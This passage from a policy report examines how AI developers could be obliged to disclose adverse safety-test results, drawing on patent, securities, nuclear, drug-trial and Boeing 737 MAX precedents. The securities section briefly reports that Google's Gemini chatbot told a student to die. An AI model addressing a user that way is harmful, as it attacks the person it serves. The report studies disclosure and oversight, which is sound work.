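| Stark and Milyavsky | What would be fair? | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The negative figure means the motorcyclist's lawyers guessed slightly less than the driver's lawyers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The $8,172 gap was itself only marginally significant, so the list had less bias to remove than in the original experiment. The students also worked online without supervision.

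The difference between the two questions is a point in favor of an objective test. "Would the regulator think this result important?" is about another person's judgment, like the question about the award, and an exercise can improve the answer. People are likely to answer "Is it fair to leave this out?" by their own standards, which listing weaknesses did little to change.

The exercise was less successful with practicing lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers across the United States to name the minimum result they hoped for in a real case heading for trial, and to estimate their chance of getting it. Some first had to give reasons why they might fail. The outcomes of 481 cases showed that the lawyers were overconfident overall. Those who had been 86% to 100% sure reached their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's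 *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Neither giving reasons nor having more years of experience made the estimates more accurate.

This study has its own limits. Only 56% of the lawyers who completed the first interview were in the final sample, mostly because trials were postponed. The lawyers were also predicting whether they would reach a goal they had set themselves, which depends on their own efforts as well as on a judge. But they had real clients and something to lose, and the researchers suggested that this investment may make people more resistant to such exercises. A developer about to release a major model is more like these lawyers than like a student working on an imaginary motorcyclist's case.

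Other remedies have done no better. Spamann reminded some of his students that they were now giving an opinion as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, but his sample was too small to rule out a useful one. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use a table to compare each piece of evidence with three competing explanations. The table did not significantly change the evidence they chose. However, the other half were already following German rules that require experts to consider alternative explanations, so the experiment tested whether a more structured method adds anything, not whether considering alternatives helps at all.

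A regulator could reasonably require developers to list the weaknesses in their safety evidence, since this takes little effort, but it shouldn't assume that writing the list will make their judgment neutral. The list would be useful to the regulator even if it changed nobody's mind at the company. However, participants in *Creating Convergence* had no tactical reason to hold anything back, because neither the opponent nor the judge saw their lists. A team that knows the regulator will read its list may write a milder one. The company could instead have an independent reviewer read the results before learning what the company hopes to claim, which would be closer to the 1995 experiment.

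### Reasonable readers who disagree

Even without role bias, an objective test is hard to apply if reasonable people disagree. Spamann's justices had no side to defend but still split 40 to 60 on who would win. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, guesses by students on the same side had a standard deviation of about $34,000, roughly four times the average gap between the two sides. Two equally honest safety teams could likewise differ from each other by more than a developer and its critics do on average.

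But people who disagree about an outcome can still agree about what is important, as Mannheimer's reasoning about McGhee illustrates. Regulators might disagree about whether one alarming run in eight should stop a release and still agree that the developer should report it. A materiality test therefore requires less agreement than a release decision. Developers would find the test easier to apply if the regulator published examples of results it considers important.

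### Judging an omission after something has gone wrong

Whoever reviews an omission may also be biased by hindsight. Babcock and colleagues define hindsight bias as the tendency to see the present as having been more predictable than it was. Suppose a developer leaves out one alarming run out of eight, and someone later uses the model to attack a power grid. The run will then look like an obvious warning, even if most specialists would have attributed it to chance at the time. A tribunal that asks what a reasonable regulator would have thought may therefore apply a much stricter standard than the developer could have foreseen.

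After an accident, the tribunal is likely to overrate the result, whereas the developer's team is likely to underrate it before the release. A developer punished for the omission may sincerely feel that the rules changed, and the tribunal may mistake ordinary partisanship for dishonesty.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In a 1977 experiment cited by Babcock and colleagues, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff had more success by asking people to give reasons events could have turned out differently. A tribunal could do the same by writing down the innocent explanations for the alarming run before deciding whether the omission was a violation. A dated note of the developer's reasons, written when the team decided to leave the result out, would also help.

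## Patent and securities law on what a reasonable reader would find important

From 1977 to 1992, the US Patent Office held applicants to nearly the same test that Opinion 280 sets for lawyers, but applied it to facts as well as law. Applicants had to disclose any information that a reasonable examiner was substantially likely to consider important in deciding on the patent. Patent examiners are technical specialists who usually hear only from the applicant, so their experience is a useful guide to how the lawyers' test might work before an AI regulator. That experience is discouraging. Applicants overwhelmed examiners with documents, and in 2011 the main patent appeals court stopped using the test.

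### The applicant's duty of candor

A patent applicant must show that the invention is new and not obvious. The examiner compares it with the "prior art," which includes earlier patents, publications and products. Bryson (2011), dissenting in *Therasense v. Becton*, explains that the examiner has to trust the applicant because the Patent Office lacks the resources to check the applicant's experiments and may have no practical way to discover some facts, such as an earlier use of the invention.

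The Office's first rule, from 1949, mentioned only fraud. In 1970, a court interpreted "fraud" to include a wider range of misconduct because the Office depended heavily on applicants' honesty. The 1977 rule added an explicit "duty of candor and good faith" and the reasonable-examiner standard. That standard closely matches Opinion 280's question about importance, but the rule's definition of materiality had no equivalent to the opinion's question about being misled.

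In 1992 the Office adopted a definition that it considered clearer and more objective. Information is material under this rule if it adds something to the file and does at least one of two things:

- It would require the examiner to reject part of the application, before considering any evidence the applicant might offer in reply.
- It refutes, or is inconsistent with, a position the applicant takes in arguing for the patent.

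Both parts are useful for AI. Under the first, applicants can't withhold a damaging document just because they think they have a good answer to it, in the same way that Cyrus couldn't leave out McGhee just because he thought he could distinguish it. The second resembles the idea of an adverse result, since it depends on what the applicant has claimed. The Office considered but-for materiality at the time and rejected it because, under that test, examiners would not have received the information they needed.

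Courts impose the severe penalty for non-disclosure. A competitor sued for infringement can argue that the patent owner deceived the Office, a defense called inequitable conduct. If the defense succeeds, the owner can't enforce any part of the patent, even if the deception concerned only one of its claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers). The owner can also lose related patents.

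### The Therasense decision

Abbott, a health-care company, applied in 1984 for a patent on a strip for testing blood sugar. Over the next 13 years, examiners repeatedly rejected the application, often because of an earlier Abbott patent. In that patent, the sensor had a protective membrane "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood." In 1997, Abbott's lawyer and its research director told the examiner that a specialist would not have read this as making the membrane optional for whole blood. On that reading, a strip without a membrane would be new, and the Patent Office granted the patent.

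But Abbott's European lawyers had told the European Patent Office that the same sentence was "unequivocally clear" and that the membrane was optional. Abbott did not mention this to the American examiner.

When Abbott sued its competitors, the trial judge, William Alsup, ruled that it could not enforce the patent. He reasoned that an examiner can read an earlier patent and discount a lawyer's spin on it, but this examiner could not know what outside evidence Abbott had left out. Similarly, a regulator that can test a finished AI model can check some of a developer's claims, but not whether the developer has told another government something different.

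On appeal, six of the Federal Circuit's eleven judges adopted a much narrower definition of materiality. Under Rader's (2011) majority opinion in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, withheld prior art is material only if the Office would have refused a claim had it known of the art. The court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct," such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. Failing to disclose prior art, or to mention it in an affidavit, does not qualify. The accuser must also prove that the applicant knew about the information, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it to deceive the Office. The dissenters agreed that the accuser should have to prove an intent to deceive.

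Rader mainly argued that taking away the whole patent is unfairly harsh when the applicant would have received it anyway and so gained nothing by the omission. He also thought the old standard had made accusations far too common, citing an estimate that they appeared in 80% of infringement suits. Fear of such accusations also led applicants to send examiners more material than the examiners could use. In one case, an applicant submitted 900 references without indicating which were the most relevant.

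Rader also criticized the 1992 rule for covering information that an examiner would dismiss after hearing the applicant's explanation. Messitte and Mannheimer, by contrast, told lawyers to cite adverse cases and explain them. Volume partly accounts for the difference, since a judge can easily read one more case and an argument about it, but an examiner who receives 900 references gets no explanation of most of them. For an AI developer, Messitte and Mannheimer's approach works if the regulator receives a short list of results with the developer's explanation of each.

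Bryson and three other judges thought that but-for materiality would give applicants little reason to be honest. Suppose an applicant knows that someone else used the invention first, which would make the patent invalid. If the applicant hides this and nobody finds out, it has a valuable patent. If a competitor finds out, the applicant loses a patent it should never have had, which leaves it no worse off than if it had disclosed the earlier use.

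His argument is convincing when losing the patent is the only penalty. It would be weaker if the Office could also fine dishonest applicants or regularly disciplined them. But the Office told the court that it couldn't rely on discipline, because it has only five years to bring charges, seldom learns of misconduct in that time and has no investigators to look for it. An AI regulator that could only withdraw permission to release a model would have the same problem.

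But-for materiality would be even harder to apply to AI than to patents. Patent law has a defined test for each claim, so a court can ask how the examiner would have applied that test to the missing document, but Anthropic's threshold for the most dangerous biological abilities is not tied to a score. A developer accused of hiding a bad result could nearly always argue that the regulator would have allowed the release anyway, and that would be hard to disprove. If the regulator only receives reports and does not decide whether to allow a release, the but-for test cannot be applied.

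Bryson also doubted that courts could separate non-disclosure from active deception. He asked how they should treat an applicant who claims to describe the prior art but knowingly leaves out the closest example. Judge O'Malley, who agreed with neither side about materiality, would have covered this kind of half-truth by treating an omission as material if it made a statement to the Office false or misleading, whether or not it affected the grant of the patent. Her test comes close to the misled question.

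O'Malley also wanted judges to choose a penalty that fits the violation, such as canceling only some of the patent's claims. The English court in Brink's Mat had likewise treated materiality and the penalty as separate questions. O'Malley expected milder penalties to make accusations less attractive as a tactic. They would also have addressed Rader's complaint about disproportionate penalties without narrowing what applicants had to disclose.

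### The Patent Office's current rule

Therasense did not change the Office's rule. The Office proposed adopting but-for materiality in 2011 and again in *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information* (2016), partly to give applicants less reason to submit marginal material. It had not finalized the change by February 2023, when USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, warned applicants about the "split" between the Office's standard and the courts'. eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the 1992 definition in June 2026.

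Patent applicants therefore have to disclose some information that a court would not punish them severely for omitting. This arrangement is sensible, though it seems to have come about by accident. An AI law could adopt it on purpose by imposing a broad duty to report adverse results and reserving the heaviest penalties for omissions that led the regulator to the wrong decision or were part of a deliberate deception.

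The USPTO manual also requires applicants to correct the record promptly if they discover that a statement to the Office, or to another government agency, was wrong or inconsistent. The Office suspended one practitioner for four years for failing to correct a declaration. Examiners can demand information that is reasonably necessary to their work even if it isn't material, so the applicant's view of materiality doesn't limit what examiners can ask for.

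The patent duty applies to individuals, not companies. It covers inventors, patent lawyers and anyone else "substantively involved" in the application. At an AI developer, a similar rule might miss an engineer who saw an alarming result but had no part in the regulatory filing. The county's lawyers avoided sanctions in Massey for much the same reason, so an AI duty should probably apply to the company as well.

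### Whether the standard or the penalty caused over-disclosure

Research supports Rader's complaint that much of what patent applicants submit is of little use. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, studied more than a thousand applications and found that when examiners rejected claims, they relied almost entirely on prior art they had found themselves rather than on the applicant's references. Those references may still have been useful, because an applicant who knows about a close reference may write narrower claims to avoid it, leaving the examiner no reason to use it in a rejection.

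*Patent Citations Reexamined* (Kuhn, Younge and Marco, 2020) found that a small minority of applications now produce a large majority of citations, and that the patents applicants cite have become less similar, on average, to the applicants' own inventions. It is hard to explain this concentration by the disclosure standard alone, because every applicant faces the same standard. Applicants with valuable patents have more to lose, which suggests that the penalty matters. But companies that file many related applications may also copy one long list into each.

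Some simple arithmetic shows how the standard and the penalty work together. Suppose a patent is worth $50 million and it costs $20 to list one more reference. If leaving the reference out creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing the patent, the expected loss is $500, so the applicant lists it:

| | Chance of the penalty | Penalty | Expected loss | List the reference for $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
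| Broad standard, severe penalty | 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $500 | Yes |
| Narrow standard, severe penalty | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 million | $50 | Yes |
| Broad standard, mild penalty | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 | No |

With so much at stake, even a standard that cuts the risk by nine-tenths does not change the applicant's decision. A milder penalty does change it, and so would making references more burdensome to list, for example by requiring applicants to explain why each one matters.

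The history of the duty is roughly consistent with this. In 1988, the Federal Circuit made it harder to prove intent to deceive, but Rader acknowledged that this alone had not reduced accusations or over-disclosure. The Office narrowed its definition of materiality in 1992, and the over-disclosure Rader described came later. The courts kept the severe penalty throughout.

But neither change was a clean experiment. According to Bryson, later decisions sometimes departed from the 1988 ruling, so applicants couldn't rely on it. The Office did not intend the 1992 definition as a sharp break, and courts kept quoting the 1977 wording. Therasense narrowed the standard for the penalty much more, yet five years later, in its 2016 proposal, the Office still cited marginal submissions as a reason to change its rule. Courts have not tried O'Malley's idea of keeping a broad standard and reducing the penalty.

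The adverse-authority rule is a rough substitute for that experiment. It uses a similar test with mild penalties, and in the reported cases lawyers disclosed too little, not too much. But citing a case takes more work than listing a reference in a patent application, because the lawyer must spend time and space arguing against it. Patent applicants therefore seem to have over-disclosed mainly because an enormous penalty was combined with disclosure that took very little effort, though the breadth of the standard probably contributed.

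The patent data also mostly concern published documents, which an examiner can find without the applicant's help. An AI developer's unpublished test results are more like the private facts in a patent case, such as an earlier secret use or a contradictory statement, because a regulator can't find them by searching. The low value of applicants' reference lists is therefore weak evidence about the value of those results.

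### What a reasonable investor would think important

Securities law requires companies to give investors certain information about their business and forbids misleading them. In TSC v. Northway (1976), the Supreme Court considered facts missing from a document sent to shareholders before a vote. It held that such a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to think it important when choosing how to vote. The Patent Office used nearly the same words a year later.

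The Court required proof only that the fact would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, not that it would have changed anyone's vote. Bryson pointed this out in arguing against but-for materiality. But the Court also rejected a lower court's test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. It thought "might" would cover too many remote possibilities. Opinion 280 also uses "might" and has the same weakness.

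Basic v. Levinson (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. The company Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. It rejected a rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides reach an agreement in principle. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, observe that people who study AI risk weigh probability and magnitude in much the same way.

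Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, and a merger would raise them to $45. A 10% chance of the merger is worth $2.50 a share, or an eighth of the price, and most investors would want to know about it. A 0.1% chance is worth 2.5 cents and probably wouldn't interest them. The Court did not reduce materiality to this calculation, but weighing an event's probability against its magnitude shows why an unlikely event can be material if it is serious enough. By the same reasoning, a developer can't dismiss a test result merely because the disaster it points to is improbable.

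Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011) addressed whether a small number of alarming results can be material. Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. Investors sued because the company had not disclosed the reports. Matrixx argued that reports of side effects couldn't be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to have arisen by chance.

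The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. But it said that materiality depends on the source, content and context of the reports, so not every report is material. It also warned against a standard so low that companies would bury investors in "an avalanche of trivial information."

Many AI tests involve too few attempts to produce statistically significant results. Suppose a new model succeeds at a dangerous task once in eight attempts, while an older model never succeeds in eight. If the models were equally capable, a single success between them would come from the new model half the time. The result is far from statistically significant, but a reasonable regulator would probably still want to know about the success, especially if no model had completed the task before. Under the reasoning in Matrixx, a developer couldn't omit it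 just because the sample was small.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

A company does not always have a duty to disclose a material fact. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur kind. A coming international limit on sulfur in ship fuel threatened demand for that storage, but the company's filings did not discuss the threat. An investor, Moab Partners, argued that a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required the company to disclose it.

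The Court ruled that investors can sue over a half-truth under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), but not over a pure omission, even if another rule required the disclosure. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and a separate statute makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the documents they file to sell shares to the public.

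Suppose one developer announces that tests placed its model below a danger threshold but omits an alarming run, while a second developer publishes nothing about the danger. Under the anti-fraud rule, investors might have a case against the first developer but not the second. The rule therefore enforces something like the misled question but not the importance question, and a company can reduce its legal risk by saying less.

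Opinion 280 avoids most of this problem because a lawyer has to make arguments to win. Many AI developers can stay silent, so a duty that applied only to misleading statements would discourage them from publishing safety claims. A law could prevent this by requiring a developer to make a specific safety claim about each major danger, which could then be checked for whether it misleads readers.

### What investors learn about AI

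Strauss and colleagues proposed using securities law to govern AI. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a material incident within four business days and describe their defenses each year. They suggested the same requirements for AI, with official guidance on which incidents are material. The 7,856 AI-related reports of corporate events they examined were almost entirely about commercial matters such as licensing deals and computing contracts.

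The October 2025 proposal would also reverse 2012 legal changes that let large companies stay private for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when it appeared, so they did not have to make regular public disclosures. But even if every developer had to make them, some adverse results would not be covered. The proposal deliberately focuses on effects on a company's operations, customers or finances rather than on what it calls "abstract" capabilities. Its examples of material incidents include major outages and errors that affect many customers. A test suggesting that an unreleased model could help make a weapon would not obviously qualify.

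In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues measured how well company filings cover the harm AI has already done. They used AI models to sort 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. They checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it warned of it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

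In half of the incidents, the company did neither. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

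Companies that mention more risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to test for this. By chance alone, 29% of the harms to society would have had an earlier warning, but only 1% did. The gap also appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

Coverage has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and most of those that had warned of a risk left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Some of the added disclosure may therefore be boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues note a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where warnings became less closely linked to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies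 to mention cyber risks whether or not they were exposed.

The study shows that investor disclosure is a poor record of harm to other people. It doesn't show that companies broke the law, because an incident may be harmful without being material to investors. Its incident records depend on news coverage, and the researchers could not see what each incident cost the company. The study also doesn't cover test results.

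Cyberattacks and weapons, the type of risk closest to dangerous-capability tests, were among the better covered. But a warning that criminals might misuse AI would count as a match, and a regulator would learn nothing from it about what a particular model did in testing.

### Why importance to investors is different

Investors judge a risk by what it could cost the company (financial materiality), while a safety regulator has to consider the harm it could do to everyone (impact materiality). Allmendinger and colleagues found that harms with identifiable victims who could sue or complain, such as privacy violations, appeared in filings much more often than harms spread across society. This only partly supports some people's argument that the two standards converge because companies that hurt others eventually pay through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

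Under the probability-and-magnitude balance from Basic, an investor could reasonably ignore a test result that a regulator could not. Suppose a test reveals a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will contribute to a disaster costing the world $5 trillion, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm to the world is $500 million. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $50 million, or one ten-thousandth of their investment.

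Investor materiality also depends on company size. A reasonable investor compares a risk with the whole business, so the same incident may be material at a small developer and immaterial at a very large one. The researchers suggest this as one reason Amazon and Apple had seldom warned of the relevant risks (Amazon in 8 of 150 incidents, Apple in 12 of 72). This is backwards for public safety, because a larger company's model may reach more people.

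Governments could make harm to the public matter more to investors by imposing larger fines, as Allmendinger and colleagues recommend. But even if a fine bankrupted the developer in the example, its shareholders could still lose no more than $500 billion. Investors would mainly want to know how likely the fine was and how large it might be, whereas a regulator needs the test conditions, the number of attempts and the logs. Securities filings are also public, and some of those details could help an attacker.

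## Reporting duties to nuclear, drug and aviation regulators

Safety regulators, unlike investors, need to know about harm to people outside the company. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have long required companies to report bad news about dangerous products. Some of these duties are open standards, which describe important information in general terms and leave someone to judge what qualifies. Others are lists of specific events or facts. Open standards and lists have both failed, in different ways.

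### The fault at North Anna

Around 1970, the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) was preparing to build four reactors at North Anna, Virginia. A local geology professor told the company's engineer at the site that there was evidence of serious faulting in the rock. The engineer didn't understand what this meant and didn't tell his superiors. In April 1973, VEPCO filed a safety report stating that faulting at the site was "neither known nor is it suspected." According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the company had begun its own study of the fault about a week earlier.

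A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, made the matter public that August. Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the government concluded that the fault was inactive and let construction continue, but it also opened an inquiry into what VEPCO had told it.

The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revoke a license for "any material false statement" in an application, but it does not mention omissions. In 1975, an NRC licensing board decided that leaving out a material fact could amount to a false statement, because the agency could not review a site independently without full information. The NRC's commissioners agreed in 1976. The omissions they considered included the Virginia Electric and Power Company's failure at public hearings to present evidence of suspected faulting, and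 its failure to hand over reports by its own geology consultant.

The Fourth Circuit upheld this reading, which treats omissions as false statements, in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), finding it consistent with the agency's duty to protect public health and safety. The Supreme Court later refused to read an anti-fraud rule the same way in *Macquarie*, so a legislature that wants AI developers to report adverse results would be wise to mention omissions explicitly.

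The commissioners treated information as material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider it in doing the job. Opinion 280 uses the same test for importance, but with a judge instead of a technical specialist. The Coalition had wanted the standard of an ordinary reasonable citizen. Specialists are the better choice when the evidence is hard to interpret, as when one test run in eight is alarming, though they may also dismiss something that would worry the public.

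The licensing board rejected but-for materiality and held that a fact was material if a staff member would or should have considered it, whether or not it affected the decision. The fault probably would not have affected the decision in this case, since it turned out to be harmless and VEPCO kept its permits. VEPCO had still broken the law, much as the gold's owners had in Brink's Mat.

The nuclear duty was much stricter about knowledge than the adverse-authority rule. Everyone in the case accepted that VEPCO had believed its statements and had not meant to deceive, but the commissioners ruled that a company could be liable without knowing that a statement was false. The licensing board also treated VEPCO as knowing whatever its employees had been told. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could escape responsibility whenever an employee or contractor failed to pass on a warning. The county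 in Massey escaped sanctions in this way.

The NRC made an exception for honest expert opinion. It cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's view because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated properly. By the same reasoning, a developer whose biologists carefully judged a model to be harmless would not be liable merely because they were wrong. The developer could still be liable for leaving out test runs that counted against their judgment.

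The penalty was small compared with the $600 million VEPCO had already invested in the site. The licensing board found 12 false statements and fined VEPCO $60,000, the most it could impose for single violations. Appeals within the agency reduced this to seven statements and $32,500. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that a temporary suspension of the license would have been a better deterrent, and suggested that the size of the investment was the real reason the board didn't order one.

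### What the nuclear rule requires now

In 1987, the NRC replaced most of this case law with a regulation, 10 CFR 50.9. Its first part, set out in the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires the information a company gives the agency, or has to keep on file, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." The second part gives the company two working days to notify the agency of any information that the company itself "has identified" as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for security.

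Materiality in the first part of the rule is objective, as it was in North Anna. The second part is subjective, because a company breaks it only by failing to report something it has recognized as significant. So the present rule is strict about half-truths and much more lenient about pure omissions.

*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo from the NRC's secretary with a marked-up draft of the rule attached, contains the reasons. Some commenters had complained that "significant" was too vague and that cautious companies would flood the agency with information. In the draft, the NRC replied that companies would not have to predict what it would consider material, which it conceded was "an arguably vague standard." They would only have to report what they already knew to be significant. The NRC could look for objective signs that a company had recognized the problem, so a denial alone would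 not necessarily be enough.

This answer reduces over-disclosure, but it can also protect a company that fails to recognize important evidence. The engineer at North Anna did not see why the professor's warning mattered. If he was the only person at VEPCO who had heard it, the company could argue under the second part of the rule that it had never identified the fault as significant. The 1973 safety report would still violate the first part. But a company that said nothing about faults might not violate either part, unless some other rule required it to discuss them. The experiments on partisan judgment suggest that people working for a developer would often fail to recognize evidence against it, so a similar rule for AI would excuse many of the omissions that matter most.

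The NRC also stopped calling every serious error a "material false statement." Most people took the phrase to mean lying, and the agency worried that fear of the label would discourage companies from providing information. It kept the label for the worst cases and graded other violations by severity. The draft put an omission in the second most serious grade if the missing information would probably have led to regulatory action, and in the third if it would probably have led the agency to reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries. The agency would normally take no action over an error that the company promptly found and corrected before anyone relied on it.

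The effect on the decision therefore helps determine the penalty, but not whether there was a violation. Judge O'Malley recommended much the same for patents in Therasense, and by then the NRC had used such a system for more than 20 years.

The duty to volunteer information covers only what no other rule already requires a company to report. By 1987 the NRC had several other reporting rules, including 10 CFR 50.72, which lists events at operating reactors that companies must report. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) explains that companies have one, four or eight hours to notify the agency of events short of an emergency, depending on the event. The commissioners had argued in 1976 that lists alone would never be enough, because important information can come from unexpected sources or take an unexpected form.

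Lists of reportable events also produce unimportant reports. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish all immediate notifications of non-emergency events. The NRC staff proposed dropping only the categories that were unimportant to safety, did not need a prompt response or were already covered by other procedures. According to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the agency proposed a broader overhaul in September 2026 that would change the reporting of defects and non-emergency events and cut routine reports. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027, as the planned date for the final version of what appears to be the same rule.

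Companies and industry groups sometimes ask the NRC to approve "topical reports," which deal with a single safety subject and can support applications for many plants. The rule on complete and accurate information covers applicants and license holders, but not everyone who submits these reports. A petitioner named Lieberman asked the agency to extend the rule to them, and the agency ended the petition in 2019. Lieberman complained to RadWaste Monitor that those who write such reports are answerable only for deliberate errors. AI developers often rely on contractors and outside evaluators, so a law that bound only developers could leave the same gap.

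### Safety reports from drug trials

Under 21 CFR 312.32, a company testing a new drug on people must report a harm to the FDA if it is serious, unexpected, and there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. Serious harms include deaths and hospital stays. A harm is unexpected if the company's written summary of the drug's known risks does not list it at that severity. The company must report within 15 days of deciding that a case qualifies, or within seven days of first hearing of it if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must also warn the doctors running its trials.

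Under the regulation, doctors in a trial report serious events to the company even if they don't think the drug was responsible. The company then decides which ones the drug may have caused and sends those to the FDA. An AI developer could do the same, with engineers passing every alarming result to a central team that decides which ones the regulator needs. This system still depends on the company's judgment about what to send, but the initial reports leave a record of what the company knew.

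Before 2010, companies commonly reported an event whenever they could not rule out the drug as its cause. Companies can rule out almost nothing in a single sick patient, so the FDA received many reports it could not use. In September 2010, the FDA raised the threshold by defining a "reasonable possibility" that a drug caused an event as one supported by evidence of a causal link.

The new rule gave examples of such evidence. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some severe liver injuries are. If the event is common among the patients even without the drug, the company has to compare groups. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 heart patients a drug and another 1,000 a placebo, and 40 people on the drug have heart attacks, compared with 20 on the placebo. The company can't learn much about the drug from any one heart attack, but the difference between the groups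 is alarming, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1% of trials.

The higher threshold did not solve the problem. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, audited a random sample of 160 reports to the FDA's office for cancer drugs and judged only 22 (14%) informative. The office had received an average of 17,686 reports a year from 2006 to 2014. If the same share held for a typical year, about 2,400 informative reports would have been mixed in with more than 15,000 uninformative ones.

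With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be from about 9% to 20%, which doesn't change the conclusion. A more important limit is that the sample came from one office. Cancer patients are often gravely ill before they take a drug, so their trials probably produce more serious events unrelated to the drug. On the other hand, the people judging the reports worked for the agency that receives them, so they could judge importance directly instead of guessing what a reasonable regulator would think.

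The most likely explanation is the same as for patent applicants, who could add an item with little effort but took a risk by omitting one. Many drug companies also run trials in several countries, and international guidance from the 1990s interpreted a "reasonable possibility" of a causal link to mean that the link could not be ruled out. A company that wanted one procedure for every country therefore had a reason to keep using this looser test.

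The FDA has since published guidance encouraging companies to review safety data across a whole trial instead of forwarding cases one at a time. This advice is useful for AI too. If a developer sent a regulator each alarming transcript separately, the regulator could not tell whether the model had misbehaved once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. A single report that gave the number of attempts, with an older model's results for comparison, would be shorter and more informative.

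### What Boeing told the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was originally meant only for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and gave it more power over the plane. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

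Boeing employees told FAA officials who were assessing the design that the MCAS software now operated more widely, but the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that decides how much training pilots need, did not know this. Boeing admitted in its January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two other employees, both technical pilots, had deceived the group through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions." The group agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it either.

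A materiality test that refers to "the regulator" can miss this problem, because the same fact may be routine to one official and decisive to another. Boeing could truthfully say it had told the FAA. Similarly, an AI developer could mention a result to a government's technical testers but not to the officials who enforce the law. The duty should therefore specify which official or office must receive the information.

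Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training.

The closest parallel to an adverse AI test result is a 2012 Boeing simulator test, described in the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he described the outcome as "catastrophic." Planes were usually certified on the assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the result. The result contradicted an assumption on which the safety case depended, although one slow reaction in one simulator session does not prove that a design is unsafe. Under the Opinion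 280 test, a reasonable regulator would surely have considered the result important.

Boeing also left at least one fault unreported after judging its importance for itself. In 2017 it discovered that a light meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. An internal review concluded that this did not affect safety, and Boeing scheduled a fix for a later software update. It told the FAA only after the first crash. A sincere review would have been a defense under a subjective test but not under an objective one, since the FAA's engineers would surely have wanted to know about a fault in the display of sensor data on a new plane.

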